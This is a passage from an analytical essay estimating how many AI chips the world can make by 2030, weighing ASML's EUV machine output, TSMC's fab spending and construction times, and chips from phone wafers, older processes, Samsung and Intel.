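Patel's figure of 75 wafers an hour is surprisingly low, since ASML's current machines can process about 220, according to Evertiq (2026). If the average machine exposed 220 wafers an hour, a gigawatt of AI chips would need only 1.2 machines, and 700 machines could make enough chips for about 600 gigawatts a year.

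Some gap is normal, because a manufacturer's rating assumes a certain amount of light per wafer and many layers need more. Patel doesn't explain how he got 75, but it can be roughly checked against TSMC's output. At 165,000 N3 wafers a month and 20 exposures each, N3 needs about 40 million exposures a year. That would take 67 machines at Patel's speed, about a quarter of those installed, or 23 at 220 wafers an hour, less than a tenth. The quarter share is easier to believe, since N3 was one of the largest users of EUV and chipmakers badly wanted more machines. The check can't distinguish 75 from, say, 100, and at 100 the ceiling would be a third higher.

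For simplicity, Patel also leaves out future improvements in machine speed, which ASML expects to be large. Dassen said in July that newer models would make up nearly all of the 2027 deliveries, so 30% more machines would add about 45% more wafer capacity than the 2026 deliveries did. ASML has to make part of this change because its older 3600D model needs a particular set of Zeiss optics, and the supply was about to run out.

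A bigger gain would come from a brighter light source, since more light means shorter exposures. ASML's current machines have 600-watt sources. The company first demonstrated a 1,000-watt source in April 2025, according to its *Our business strategy*. In February 2026, an ASML engineer told Reuters that the new source could sustain this power under the conditions customers need. ASML expects a machine with this source to process about 330 wafers an hour, 50% more than today.

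The new source's timing limits how much it can add to output in 2030. heise online's *EUV Lithography* reports that ASML expects the technology to be ready for mass production by 2030, when most of the machines in the table will already be in fabs. If only the 110 machines delivered in 2030 had the new source, they would count as 165 machines and raise the year-end total by about 7%.

Upgrades to existing machines could raise output sooner. Chipmakers should have about 340 EUV machines by the end of 2026. Making them all 10% faster would add as much capacity as 34 new ones, about half a year of ASML's production, and the machines are already in finished cleanrooms. ASML's sales from servicing and upgrading installed machines rose from €2.49 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to €3.29 billion in the third. trend.at's *ASML erzielt Rekordumsatz im dritten Quartal* (2026) reports that Fouquet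 found the upgrade business surprisingly strong. These figures include ordinary maintenance and older types of machine, so they don't show how much EUV capacity the upgrades added. Faster lithography machines raise a fab's output only if its other equipment can keep up.

### Fewer exposures for each wafer

A chipmaker can also try to use EUV less, for example with high-NA machines. These may need only one exposure to draw a very fine layer, while a standard machine needs two or three.

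By October 2025 customers had run more than 300,000 wafers on high-NA machines, according to ASML. That is roughly half of what Patel's average machine exposes in a year, so the technology was still at the trial stage. In July 2026 ASML announced that Intel was using high-NA to produce some laptop processors. But ASML sold only one high-NA machine in the second quarter, and an analyst on the July call cited TSMC's view that the machines were too expensive. Fouquet replied that the cost advantage would come once they were as mature as the standard ones. ASML expected larger shipments only from 2028 onward, according to Statementdog's *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2025 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, a summary of the company's October 2025 call. High-NA machines will probably add little to AI chip output before 2030.

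Designers could also move some layers from EUV to deep-ultraviolet machines, which can print fine patterns by exposing a layer several times. ASML plans to expand production of its most advanced deep-ultraviolet machines at the same rate, from about 130 in 2026 to 170 in 2027 and possibly 220 in 2028. Cutting the number of EUV exposures on an N3 wafer from 20 to 15 would reduce the exposures needed per gigawatt by about 14% and raise the ceiling under ASML's plan from 216 to 250 gigawatts.

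Fouquet said, though, that memory makers were replacing multiple deep-ultraviolet exposures with single EUV ones because that was cheaper. If memory wafers went from five EUV exposures to eight, a gigawatt would need about 2.5 million exposures and the ceiling would fall to 172 gigawatts. A severe shortage of EUV machines would give memory makers a reason to stop this shift, but they would then need more process steps and more deep-ultraviolet machines to make the same chips.

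All of these figures are for Rubin, and by 2030 AI companies will be buying different chips, many made on newer processes. Those chips may need more exposures per wafer. They should also do more computing per watt, which a ceiling measured in gigawatts does not capture.

### The share that AI can get

The largest omission by far is that EUV machines also make chips for phones, PCs and ordinary servers. At 3.5 machines per gigawatt, the earlier estimate of 22 gigawatts from N3 in 2026 would require about 77 machines, or 28% of the 275 installed. AI's share will rise as AI companies take more of N3 and buy more memory. But reaching 200 gigawatts would require every EUV machine in the world, including those that make Apple's phone processors.

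Suppose that by 2030 AI gets 60% of EUV exposures, the same as its share of N3 wafers in 2026. The 755 machines in ASML's plan would then make 129 gigawatts of AI chips a year. If the average machine were also 25% faster than Patel assumes, output would rise to 162 gigawatts. If each memory wafer also needed eight exposures, output would fall back to 129 gigawatts.

The division of machines between logic and memory also matters, because TSMC can't make accelerators with a machine that is in a memory fab. In Patel's calculation, N3 logic wafers need 55% of the exposures. Logic accounted for 51% of the value of ASML's new machine sales, across all types, in the second quarter of 2026 and memory for 49%, so the mix looks roughly right for AI. Patel expects China to have working EUV machines by 2030 but not to make them in volume, so it could not add much to the supply.

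### Beside the plans of the AI companies

In March 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted to add a gigawatt of computing power a week in 2030, or 52 gigawatts a year. Patel considers this compatible with his 200-gigawatt ceiling because it is about a quarter of the total, roughly the share he expected OpenAI to get of the Blackwell GPUs deployed in 2026. If AI used 60% of the lithography machines, however, OpenAI would need 40% of the world's AI chips.

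Patel thinks Anthropic and Google would each need about as much capacity as OpenAI, and the three together would need 156 gigawatts. Elon Musk wanted to put 100 gigawatts a year into space by 2028 or 2029. Under ASML's plan, there would be 535 EUV machines at the end of 2028, enough for 153 gigawatts if they all made AI chips. If 60% of them did, they would be enough for 92 gigawatts, less than Musk's project alone would need.

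A limit of 200 gigawatts is ample for any one company but tight for all of them together. It is also far above what the industry made in 2026. Going from 22 gigawatts to 129 in four years would require growth of 56% a year, close to the 65% a year that Dean forecast for chip production through 2027. There would be enough lithography machines for this growth if chipmakers had fabs to put them in.

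Most of that growth would come from AI taking a larger share of the machines, and that share can rise only so far. The number of machines grows by about 25% a year through 2028 on ASML's plan. If ASML then keeps making 110 a year, that growth slows to 17% in 2030 and 15% in 2031. Once AI has taken most of the exposures that other buyers will give up, the number of AI chips can grow only about as fast as the number of machines, plus whatever chipmakers gain from faster machines and from needing fewer exposures per chip.

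## The case that money will build enough new fabs

Chipmakers need more fabs to use the machines that ASML plans to build. Each fab costs billions of dollars, but that is little compared with what AI companies spend on computing, so those companies could afford many more.

### What fabs cost compared with chips

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Dean, the forecaster who had expected wafers to stay plentiful, make this argument in detail in *Thoughts on the AI buildout* (2025). They point out that Nvidia's 2025 earnings, about $100 billion, would cover three years of TSMC's capital spending. TSMC puts its total for 2023 to 2025 at $101 billion.

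The contrast is greater still if one counts only the part of TSMC that works for Nvidia:

- TSMC's capital spending over five years was $150 billion, which is $30 billion a year if fabs last five years.
- Nvidia used about 20% of TSMC's capacity, or $6 billion a year.
- Nvidia's revenue in 2025 was about $200 billion.

Dwarkesh and Dean call this gap a "fab capex overhang" and think Nvidia could pay for an entire new process. Five years is a cautious estimate of a fab's life. TSMC says its profit margins on a process are generally very high once it has written off the equipment, so old fabs keep earning.

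The $6 billion leaves out TSMC's staff, materials, research and profit. A fairer figure is what customers paid TSMC for accelerators in 2025, which was roughly $22 billion, or a high-teens percentage of its $122 billion revenue. If TSMC had charged twice as much for them and Nvidia had paid the whole increase, Nvidia's earnings would have fallen by about a fifth.

The numbers for 2026 look similar. TSMC's capital budget for all its products is about $62 billion, which would pay for little more than one gigawatt of data center capacity at $50 billion per gigawatt. TSMC could make 22 gigawatts of AI chips on N3 in 2026, and the data centers for those chips would cost about $1.1 trillion. Buyers could double TSMC's budget by spending about 6% more than that and giving the extra money to TSMC.

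Money for fabs is therefore not scarce. The harder problems are who takes the risk of building them and how soon they can produce chips.

### Why TSMC built less than its customers wanted

In *TSMC Risk* (January 2026), Ben Thompson of the technology newsletter Stratechery blames the shortage on TSMC's earlier caution. He notes that TSMC raised its capital spending sharply in 2021 but let it fall in 2023 and 2024, the two years after ChatGPT appeared. New fabs take years to build, so how many chips TSMC could make in 2026 depended on what it had spent in those years.

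Thompson thinks this caution was rational. Nearly all of a foundry's costs are capital spending, so they barely fall when orders do. Building too many fabs would also push down TSMC's prices for years. If TSMC builds too few, it misses out on some profit, but its customers miss out on far more. In late 2025 Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta all told investors that demand for AI computing exceeded what they could supply.

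An example with invented numbers shows how large the conflict can be. Suppose a fab costs $20 billion and lasts five years, so TSMC writes off $4 billion a year. At full output, the fab brings in $10 billion a year from wafers and costs $2 billion to run, which leaves a profit of $4 billion after the write-off. If the demand never comes, the fab stands empty and TSMC loses $4 billion a year. On these numbers, TSMC should build only if it thinks the demand is at least 50% likely.

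Now suppose TSMC's customers would earn another $30 billion a year from the chips. The fab is then worth building for TSMC and its customers together, even if the demand is only 11% likely. If the probability is between 11% and 50%, TSMC is right to refuse to build it, and its customers lose a fab they would have wanted.

Fabs take years to build, which makes it harder to decide whether to build them. On TSMC's July call, Wei expected very strong demand until about 2029 or 2030, perhaps with a dip on the way. By his estimate of construction times, a fab that TSMC approved that month would reach full output between mid-2029 and mid-2031. It would have to earn back most of its cost after the period his forecast covered.

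Thompson concludes that customers cannot solve this by pleading with TSMC, and that only the fear of losing orders to Samsung or Intel would make it invest more. Wei's statements in 2026 partly support him. In April Wei said that TSMC planned its capacity around customers' demand, not around competitors. By July he was saying that competition was the first thing TSMC considered, and in October he said that the company did not intend to leave business to others, according to 张. TSMC had raised its budget in the meantime, but demand had also grown, and Morningstar read the July increase as a response to the cloud companies' larger budgets for 2027.

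Culpium's *TSMC to Musk* calls the criticism of TSMC "untrue and unfair" and notes that its critics have said nothing about the memory shortage. This is a good objection, because three large companies compete to make memory, yet in 2026 it was at least as scarce as advanced wafers. Competition gives each company a reason to build, but all of them fear a glut. Blaming TSMC is also easier in hindsight, because its advanced lines seemed to have spare capacity in 2023.

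### How customers could take over the risk

TSMC would build more if its customers bore some of the loss from an empty fab. They could do this in several ways, and the same hypothetical fab shows how much each would help. The prepayment in the table counts towards the price of later wafers, but TSMC keeps it if the customer never orders them.

| Arrangement | Yearly profit if full | Yearly loss if empty | TSMC builds if demand is at least this likely |
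|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary orders | $4 billion | $4 billion | 50% |
| Wafer prices 50% higher | $9 billion | $4 billion | 31% |
| Customers prepay $10 billion | $4 billion | $2 billion | 33% |
| Customers must pay the write-offs even if they cancel | $4 billion | None | Any probability |

Higher prices reward TSMC only if demand appears, so they don't address its main worry, which is that demand will fall short. Orders that customers cannot cancel address it best. A prepayment of half the building cost does almost as much, and it costs customers nothing extra if they later buy the wafers. Orders that can't be cancelled would also make customers' forecasts more reliable, because a company that has to pay for capacity it doesn't use has less reason to exaggerate.

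A customer could also pay for a production line outright and have TSMC run it. The customer would then want the line's wafers for itself, but TSMC says it doesn't favor any customer. If TSMC shared the wafers, rivals would benefit from a line they hadn't paid for, so each customer has some reason to wait for another to pay. Guarantees also add to a customer's debts and obligations, which mattered more after AI shares fell in the autumn of 2026.

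TSMC could have raised prices much further than it did. In January it promised that its pricing would stay "strategic, not opportunistic," and in July Wei said he would like to charge four or five times as much but that customers could not survive it. His claim is more convincing for phone makers than for Nvidia. Quadrupling the price of accelerator wafers in 2025 would have cost AI chip designers about $66 billion, and Nvidia alone earned $100 billion that year.

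TSMC keeps its prices below what AI companies would pay, so much of the profit from the shortage goes to chip designers, who own no fabs. This may greatly reduce how much TSMC spends on construction. TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* says TSMC's capital spending has stayed at around 30% of revenue for three years. At that ratio, another $66 billion of annual revenue would add about $20 billion a year for fabs and equipment.

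TSMC doesn't need higher prices to pay for fabs, though. In the third quarter of 2026 its operations generated NT$920 billion in cash, and it spent less than half of that, NT$443 billion, on capital investment. It also held $126 billion in cash and securities. TSMC could have paid for more construction itself, so customers can help more by protecting it against the risk that a new fab sits empty.

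### How TSMC's spending grew

TSMC did start to spend much more. Its capital spending rose from $29.8 billion in 2024 to $40.9 billion in 2025. In January 2026 it planned to spend $52–56 billion that year, and in July it raised the plan to $60–64 billion. The midpoint, $62 billion, is 52% more than it spent in 2025.

By the end of September, TSMC had spent $40.6 billion. To reach even the lower end of its plan, it had to spend another $19.4 billion in the last quarter, well above the $15.7 billion it had spent in its highest quarter that year. TSMC must have been expecting large deliveries and construction bills, and it could hardly have spent a bigger budget that year.

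It gave no figure for 2027. 张 reports forecasts of $85 billion from Goldman Sachs and $90 billion from UBS, and an average of $75 billion in a Bloomberg survey. Those would be increases of 21% to 45%.

Capacity will grow more slowly than spending. TSMC said in January that capacity for a given number of wafers a month costs substantially more for N2 than for N3, and will cost even more for A14, the process due in 2028. Equipment prices are also rising, according to AlphaSense's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings*, a summary of the October call. Only $43–50 billion of the 2026 budget is for advanced processes.

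The spending includes four new N3 fabs. In April TSMC announced one in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, for the first half of 2027, one in Arizona for the second half of 2027, and one in Japan for 2028. In October it moved the Arizona fab to the third quarter of 2027 and added a second fab in Tainan for the first half of 2028. It also expected the yearly capacity of the N2 family, which includes a later version called A16, to more than double in 2027.

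Other announcements are less definite. In July TSMC promised another $100 billion for Arizona, bringing the total there to $265 billion, and Wei said this would probably mean four or more additional fabs. Some of them will do packaging. When analysts asked for a schedule, he said TSMC had no firm one and that it depended on the market. TSMC also plans 13 fabs in Taiwan and five or six abroad over the next several years, but these numbers include packaging plants.

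### From empty land to finished wafers

Wei says a fab takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full production. In January 2026, TSMC said its first Arizona fab was in production, the second was built and waiting for equipment, the third was under construction, and the company was applying for permits for the fourth. It had also just bought a second large plot of land nearby.

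A new fab needs a site with permits, water and a lot of electricity. A chipmaker can't get permits faster by spending more, but it can buy land and apply for permits long before it needs them, as TSMC did in Arizona.

Contractors then put up the shell and fit out the cleanroom with air filters, power lines and pipes for gases and chemicals. Money helps most at this stage because it pays for larger crews and longer shifts, and lets a chipmaker start a building before it is sure what it will make there. TSMC's second fab in Japan was already under construction in January, but the company did not choose a process for it, N3, until April.

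This probably also explains the short lead times in Tainan. TSMC announced the first N3 fab there at most 15 months before production was due to begin, and the second at most 21 months before. Wei calls two years the minimum for a new fab, so construction was very likely under way, or at least well prepared, when he announced them.

The tools come next, and they make up most of a fab's cost. Arizona's second fab had a finished building by mid-January 2026, and TSMC expects volume production in the third quarter of 2027, so this stage and the next will take about a year and a half there. Paying toolmakers more can help one chipmaker get its machines sooner. But while supply is short, as AlphaSense says it was in October, most of those machines would otherwise have gone to another fab. Total capacity grows faster only when toolmakers increase their output, and output of EUV machines is among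 the slowest to increase.

Engineers then have to qualify the fab, which means proving that it makes working chips as reliably as existing ones. They run trial wafers, measure the defects, adjust the machines and try again. A wafer spends 14 to 20 weeks in an advanced fab, so a team can complete only about three full rounds in sequence each year. Engineers can test parts of the process separately and run many trial wafers at once, but money does little to shorten a full round.

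The ramp, in which the fab adds machines and raises its output and yield, takes the final one to two years. Experienced staff make it faster, and TSMC can send people who have already run N3 at other fabs, which a new company can't do. The wait is longer for a process that doesn't exist yet. Wei said in July that developing A14, building its capacity and bringing it to full production takes five to seven years.

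During 2026 TSMC raised its budget by about $8 billion and said it was speeding up wherever it could. The production date for Arizona's second fab moved from the second half of 2027 to the third quarter of that year, at most three months earlier. Extra spending late in a project evidently saves little time.

### What decisions made in 2026 can add

Wei told investors in January that the year's capital spending would add almost nothing to output in 2026 and only a little in 2027. Stratechery quotes him as looking to 2028 and 2029 for a significant increase.

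| Year | Decisions made in 2026 that can add wafers | Decisions that come too late |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Moving tools into buildings that are finished or nearly finished, such as Arizona's second fab | Starting any new building |
| 2028 | Equipping buildings already under way, such as the fab in Japan | Most new buildings |
| 2029 | Starting new buildings on land that is ready | Projects still waiting for a site or a permit |

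A building that TSMC approved in January 2026 could start production between January 2028 and January 2029, and reach full output between January 2029 and January 2031. Each wafer would become accelerators about half a year after entering the line.

TSMC has not said how many wafers the four new N3 fabs will make. As a rough guess, suppose that each one eventually makes 25,000 a month, that output rises steadily over 18 months, and that every fab opens in the middle of the period TSMC has given:

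| | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra N3 wafers | 70,000 | 500,000 | 1.04 million | 1.2 million |
| Increase over mid-2026 capacity | 4% | 25% | 53% | 61% |
| Gigawatts of chips, if all for AI | 1 | 9 | 19 | 22 |

If the fabs are twice as large, these additions double, but output in 2027 still rises very little because fabs that open that year don't produce much until 2028. If each of them opened six months earlier, the extra output in 2028 would rise from 500,000 wafers to about 800,000. A finished cleanroom is therefore valuable even before there are tools to put in it.

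N2 will matter more as accelerators move to newer processes. It brought in only 8% of wafer revenue in the third quarter of 2026, so doubling its capacity in 2027 starts from a low level. Phones will also take part of the increase. Wei expects N2 to become larger than N3, and A14 larger than N2. Most of the capacity that money can add for AI by 2029 is likely to come from the N2 family, with N3 covering more of the gap before then.

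TSMC's forecast suggests how much growth "enough" would have to cover: it expects its revenue from AI accelerators to rise by a percentage in the mid-to-high fifties each year from 2024 to 2029, or roughly ninefold in all. In October it said growth would probably be faster. Higher prices and wafers taken from other products can provide part of that growth, but new fabs will add little before 2028. When asked in July whether supply would still be short at the end of 2027, Wei gave no guarantee either way.

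### Subsidies and fabs outside Taiwan

A government can share the risk of an empty fab, as a customer can. If it paid a quarter of the cost of the hypothetical $20 billion fab, TSMC would write off $3 billion a year and would build if the demand were at least 38% likely, compared with 50% without the subsidy. A prepayment or a guarantee would lower that threshold further.

Wei plays down the importance of such support. In July he said that TSMC had also received government money, without announcing it. He called money nice to have, but said that technology, manufacturing and customers' trust were what counted. TSMC has so much cash that it depends less on public money than a weaker foundry, which might not be able to build at all without it.

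For TSMC, subsidies mainly offset the higher cost of producing abroad. It expects its new foreign fabs to reduce its gross margin by nearly two percentage points in 2026 and by three to four points in the next few years. Its sales forecast for the last quarter of 2026 equals about $213 billion a year, so three to four points would be $6.4–8.5 billion a year. Part of that is the start-up cost of any new fab, which should shrink as the fabs fill. Even $8.5 billion is less than a tenth of what Nvidia earned in 2025, so customers who want American wafers could pay the extra cost themselves.

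Whether a subsidized fab adds to the world's supply depends on what is scarce. If machines and experienced engineers are the limit, a fab in Arizona takes some of them from Taiwan, and the subsidy mostly changes where TSMC makes its wafers. If land or electricity is the limit, a foreign site adds capacity that Taiwan could not have provided. TSMC gives its newest process priority on Taiwanese land because it wants those fabs close to its researchers. Foreign sites are therefore a natural place for extra N3 capacity, and the fabs in Arizona and Japan probably do add to the world's supply.

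Stratechery noted in January that chips made in Arizona also had to be sent to Taiwan for packaging and testing. TSMC was then still applying for permits for its first advanced packaging plant in Arizona. Until that plant opens, more wafers from Arizona will add work for packaging lines that were already full.

### A fab that a customer pays for

Elon Musk has gone further than other customers. In March 2026 he announced Terafab, a plan to make his own chips for AI, robots and data centers in space. Tesla and SpaceX would run it together in Austin, Texas, according to Carlson and Grush (2026). TrendForce, citing Bloomberg, reports that his team had approached the big equipment makers and was aiming for its first chips around 2029. Samsung suggested that Tesla instead take extra capacity at the fab Samsung was building in Taylor, Texas.

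Terafab's goal is a million wafers a month, according to KrASIA, about six times TSMC's N3 capacity in mid-2026. If these were all N3 wafers and each needed 20 EUV exposures, Terafab would need about 400 EUV machines running at the speed Patel gives, more than chipmakers worldwide will probably have at the end of 2026. In June Wei wished Musk "good luck" and said the project would take a long time.

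By October, TSMC and Musk were negotiating. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC evaluating Texas production, cooperation with Terafab* (2026) reports that Wei confirmed he was considering a collaboration in Texas. He was open to various forms of partnership but insisted that TSMC operate the fab, as Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms it is considering Terafab chipmaking expansion with Elon Musk* also reports. According to 黃's *台積電法說》合作Terafab有譜？* (2026), Musk had said that his own companies would build and run Terafab and that TSMC might lease part of it.

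An agreement on Wei's terms could solve the problem Thompson describes. Musk's companies could pay for the building and equipment and take the loss if demand fell, while TSMC supplied a working process and people who know how to run it. TSMC's experience could also shorten qualification and the ramp, which are probably the riskiest stages for a newcomer. But Terafab would need a finished building and a great many machines, and in October TSMC's teams were still assessing whether Texas was a suitable place to build.

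## The case for existing factories: phones, older processes and rival manufacturers

New fabs will add few wafers before 2028. Until then, extra AI chips have to come from factories that already exist or are almost finished. Some of these make N3 chips for phones, some run older processes, and some belong to TSMC's rivals. The extra chips will arrive sooner if the factory and the chip design need little change.

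### Taking N3 wafers from phones

Phone makers are the largest users of TSMC's N3 process after AI companies. They were due to get 437,000 N3 wafers in 2026, according to Chiam and colleagues. That is about 22% of what the N3 lines could make in a year at their mid-2026 capacity. Nvidia's Rubin and Google's TPU v7 already use N3, so TSMC can make them on these wafers instead of phone chips without waiting for a new design. The accelerators would ship about half a year later.

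| Phone wafers moved to AI | Wafers | Rubin GPUs | Or TPU v7 | Gigawatts, if Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 22,000 | 0.1 million | 0.3 million | 0.4 |
| 25% | 109,000 | 0.7 million | 1.5 million | 2 |
| All | 437,000 | 2.8 million | 6 million | 8 |

The chip numbers for 5% and 25% come from Chiam and colleagues, and the last row is four times the 25% case. The gigawatt figures are based on an assumed 55,000 N3 wafers per gigawatt.

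Eight gigawatts would be a large one-time addition to the 22 that N3 could supply in 2026. If TSMC kept using these wafers for AI, yearly output would stay 8 gigawatts higher, but it would not rise by another 8 the next year, because no N3 wafers would be left to move from phones to AI.

Phone makers may give up some wafers even if nobody outbids them. In March 2026, their orders assumed that phone sales would grow by a low single-digit percentage, but Chiam and colleagues saw signs that expensive memory would instead reduce sales by a low double-digit percentage. If phone makers needed 15% fewer wafers than they had ordered, that would free about 66,000, enough for 1.2 gigawatts.

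Forecasts already include a much bigger shift. AI's share of N3 is expected to rise from just under 60% in 2026 to 86% in 2027. At mid-2026 capacity, that increase is about 515,000 wafers, or 9 gigawatts of AI chips. This is more wafers than phones use, and the rest would come mainly from PC and server processors. Adding 8 gigawatts from phones to a 2027 forecast would therefore probably count most of them twice. The 14% of N3 left for other products would make only about 5 gigawatts of AI chips.

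Part of that remainder will be hard to get. Patel says TSMC would rather allocate wafers to Amazon's Graviton, an ordinary server processor, than to its Trainium accelerator, because it expects demand for server processors to be steadier. AI systems also need more server processors as they do more work besides running the model.

Phones also use N2, and Apple had most of the N2 wafers in 2026. Patel expects its share to fall to about half in 2027 and much further after that. AI companies could not simply have bought Apple's N2 wafers in March 2026, because most of their N2 designs were still more than a year away. Patel doesn't expect TSMC to drop Apple. He thinks TSMC is more likely to supply slightly fewer wafers than Apple orders, since Apple has traditionally ordered about 10% too many and cut back later in the year.

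### Getting more N3 wafers from the same buildings

TSMC can also make more N3 wafers in its existing buildings. In April it said it was converting N5 tools in Taiwan to N3, according to TechSoda. The two processes share many types of machine, so a conversion needs much less new equipment than an empty fab.

But each converted tool reduces the supply of N5 wafers, which AI companies also need, mainly for Blackwell. Conversion adds the most AI chips when the tools would otherwise be idle or making non-AI chips.

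Another method is to send a wafer to a different fab for some of its steps. About 50 of an N3 wafer's 70 mask steps use older deep-ultraviolet machines, which N7 and N5 fabs also have. If those machines limit an N3 line's output and TSMC moves 5 of the 50 steps elsewhere, 45 remain per wafer, so the line can process 11% more wafers. If EUV machines are the limit, moving these steps does not increase output.

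TSMC is also closing two old fabs that use 6-inch and 8-inch wafers, so that it can use the space to support advanced processes. Even if the buildings don't suit EUV machines, TSMC could move other work into them to free space elsewhere.

TechNode reports that N3 capacity could rise from about 165,000 wafers a month to 180,000 by the end of 2026, which gives an idea of how much these methods achieve. None of the new N3 fabs opens before 2027, so nearly all of that increase must come from existing buildings. An extra 15,000 wafers a month would make 3.3 gigawatts of Rubin chips a year, more than a quarter of what the phone wafers would make.

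### Making modern accelerators on N7

TSMC still has many N7 lines, which use a process from 2018. In his March interview with Patel, Dwarkesh asked why AI companies don't have new accelerators made on those lines.

He compared Nvidia's A100, an N7 chip from 2020, with Blackwell. The A100 does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, and he put Blackwell at a little over 1,000 trillion, only about three times as many. Part of that gain came from better design, which Nvidia could repeat on N7. He guessed that TSMC could make as many N7 wafers as N3 wafers, about 150,000 a month, and that each N7 wafer would provide half as much computing power. He thought this might add 50 or 100 gigawatts.

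The comparison favors N7 even more than he suggested. The A100 has one large die and Blackwell has two, so on his figures each die became only 1.6 times as fast. (Patel gives Blackwell 1,000 to 2,000 trillion, which would make each die up to 3.2 times as fast.) But 50 gigawatts is too high. At 150,000 wafers a month, N7 would supply 1.8 million a year. If each did half the work of an N3 wafer, they would replace 900,000 N3 wafers, enough for 16 gigawatts of Rubin chips. TSMC would also have to stop making everything else on N7.

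Patel agrees that companies might do this if they became desperate enough for computing power. But he thinks this is unlikely because he expects an N7 chip to lose much more than half its performance.

He begins with number formats. Nvidia designed the A100 for 16-bit numbers, the H100's generation (Hopper) for 8-bit ones, and Rubin mainly for 4-bit and 6-bit ones. A chip can do more operations at once when each number has fewer bits, so comparing every chip at 16 bits hides much of the progress. This is a good reason to distrust Dwarkesh's comparison, but it doesn't count against N7, because a new N7 chip could use 4-bit numbers too.

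Transistor density is harder to get around. N7 fits fewer transistors on a die, and the lithography machine limits how large the die can be. A designer therefore has to spread a model over more dies and move more data between them. Large models already need many chips. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, ran its main model on groups of 160 GPUs more than a year before the interview. Each time data leaves a chip, it slows down:

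| Where the data moves | Rough speed, by Patel's figures |
|---|---|
| Inside a chip | Tens to hundreds of terabytes a second |
| Between chips in a rack | About one terabyte a second |
| Between racks | About 0.1 terabytes a second |

Patel gives the example of serving DeepSeek's model and Kimi K2.5, another Chinese model, at 100 tokens a second. He says Blackwell performs about 20 times as well as Hopper at this, though it can do only two or three times as much arithmetic per second. Both models use 8-bit numbers, so Blackwell's 4-bit arithmetic can't explain the gap. He attributes it partly to networking, since 72 Blackwell GPUs can exchange data at full speed, compared with eight GPUs in an H100 server.

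This example shows that arithmetic alone is a poor measure of a chip, but it doesn't show that N7 is a bad choice. Patel says Hopper and Blackwell use the same generation of process, so the factor of 20 must come from design, networking and software, and Nvidia could bring some of those improvements to N7. The dispute depends mostly on how much of Rubin's performance comes from the features that Patel says would be impossible on N7, and he doesn't give a figure for that.

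Dwarkesh then asked about joining more dies in one package. Patel said this would work on N7 and that Huawei had put two dies in one of its Ascend accelerators. Tesla went further with Dojo, which had 25 chips on a wafer-sized unit but no room for HBM. Larger packages are also harder to cool and to supply with data.

He added that designers can use the same packaging on N3, so AI companies would choose N3 wafers over N7 if they could get either. But once they have bought every N3 wafer they can get, an N7 accelerator only has to be better than no additional accelerator.

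The potential gain depends on how many N7 wafers AI could get and how much work each could do. If N7 makes 1.8 million wafers a year, the results in gigawatts of Rubin chips doing the same work are:

| Work done per wafer, compared with N3 | All N7 wafers | A third of them |
|---|---|---|
| 50% (Dwarkesh's guess) | 16 | 5.5 |
| 20% | 6.5 | 2.2 |
| 5% (if process explained a gap of 20 times) | 1.6 | 0.5 |

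Older chips also need more electricity for the same work. If a wafer's worth of N7 chips draws as much power as a wafer's worth of Rubins but does 20% of the work, each token takes five times as much electricity. Matching the output of 2.2 gigawatts of Rubin data centers would then require 11 gigawatts of N7 data centers.

Memory, which this part of the interview did not cover, may be an even bigger problem. A conventional N7 accelerator needs HBM and advanced packaging just as an N3 one does, and both are scarce. A company with limited HBM would get more tokens by pairing it with N3 dies. N7 accelerators make sense only if logic wafers are clearly scarcer than memory, or if the chip needs little HBM.

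New N7 accelerators would also be slow to arrive, because designing a chip takes more than a year and the wafers then need about half a year to become accelerators. A project that began at the end of 2026 would probably deliver in the second half of 2028, when new N3 fabs will be starting to add capacity. TSMC already moves capacity among N7, N5 and N3, according to TechSoda. Spare N7 machines would probably help AI more if they took over steps in making N3 wafers than if they made new N7 accelerators.

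### Samsung and Intel

To move an AI chip from TSMC to Samsung or Intel, engineers have to lay it out again, because each foundry has its own transistors, wiring rules and library of ready-made circuits. They also have to check that signals arrive on time, and make and test samples.

This rules out quick relief for most designs. In late November 2026 Samsung was competing to make two server processors, Amazon's Graviton 6 and Google's Axion 3, on its 2 nm process. TecStudio's *Samsung pode fabricar CPUs de 2 nm para Amazon e Google* (2026) reports that large orders would not begin until 2028. *Samsung weighs outsourcing Google TPU back-end design as 2nm demand grows* (Wang, 2026) reports that Samsung's engineers were also stretched, so it was considering hiring outside firms to lay out part of a Google chip.

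By early December 2026, the two companies had these customers and prospects for AI chips and the processors that run beside them:

| Customer | Foundry | Product | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Samsung | Groq 3, an inference chip | In production |
| Tesla | Samsung, with TSMC as a second source | AI5 and AI6, mainly for cars and robots | AI6 in volume in late 2027 at the earliest |
| Broadcom | Samsung | Chips on 2 nm and newer processes | Agreement through 2030, size of wafer orders unclear |
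| Preferred Networks, a Japanese AI firm | Samsung | 2 nm accelerators | Confirmed by Samsung |
| Google | Samsung | One die of a future TPU | Reported |
| Amazon and Google | Samsung | Server processors | Under discussion |
| Unnamed | Intel | Chips on 18A-P | Signed in November |
| Microsoft | Intel | Packaging, and Intel's own server processors | Signed in November |

#### Samsung's capacity and yield

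Samsung began mass-producing 2 nm chips in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Samsung's fab roadmaps examined*, but TSMC's foundry revenue was still about 11 times Samsung's in early 2026. Samsung had plenty of spare capacity when the AI boom began. Its foundry lines were only about half full in late 2024, but they were about 80% full in early 2026. *Samsung Foundry nears full utilization, but 2nm yields remain a hurdle* (Wang, 2026) reported that they were heading for nearly full use by August. The 4 nm line had been full since late 2025. AI companies can therefore expect little more output from Samsung's existing lines.

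Most of the extra wafers will have to come from Samsung's new fab in Taylor, Texas. Samsung started building it in 2022 but slowed down because it had no committed customers. Farooqui reported in November 2026 that trial production could begin by December (*Samsung Texas plant could enter trial chip production by next month*). Samsung plans volume production for 2027, with a goal of 50,000 wafers a month.

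That is 600,000 wafers a year. They would be enough for 11 gigawatts of data center accelerators if all of them were used for that purpose and each were as productive as a TSMC N3 wafer, but neither condition is likely to hold.

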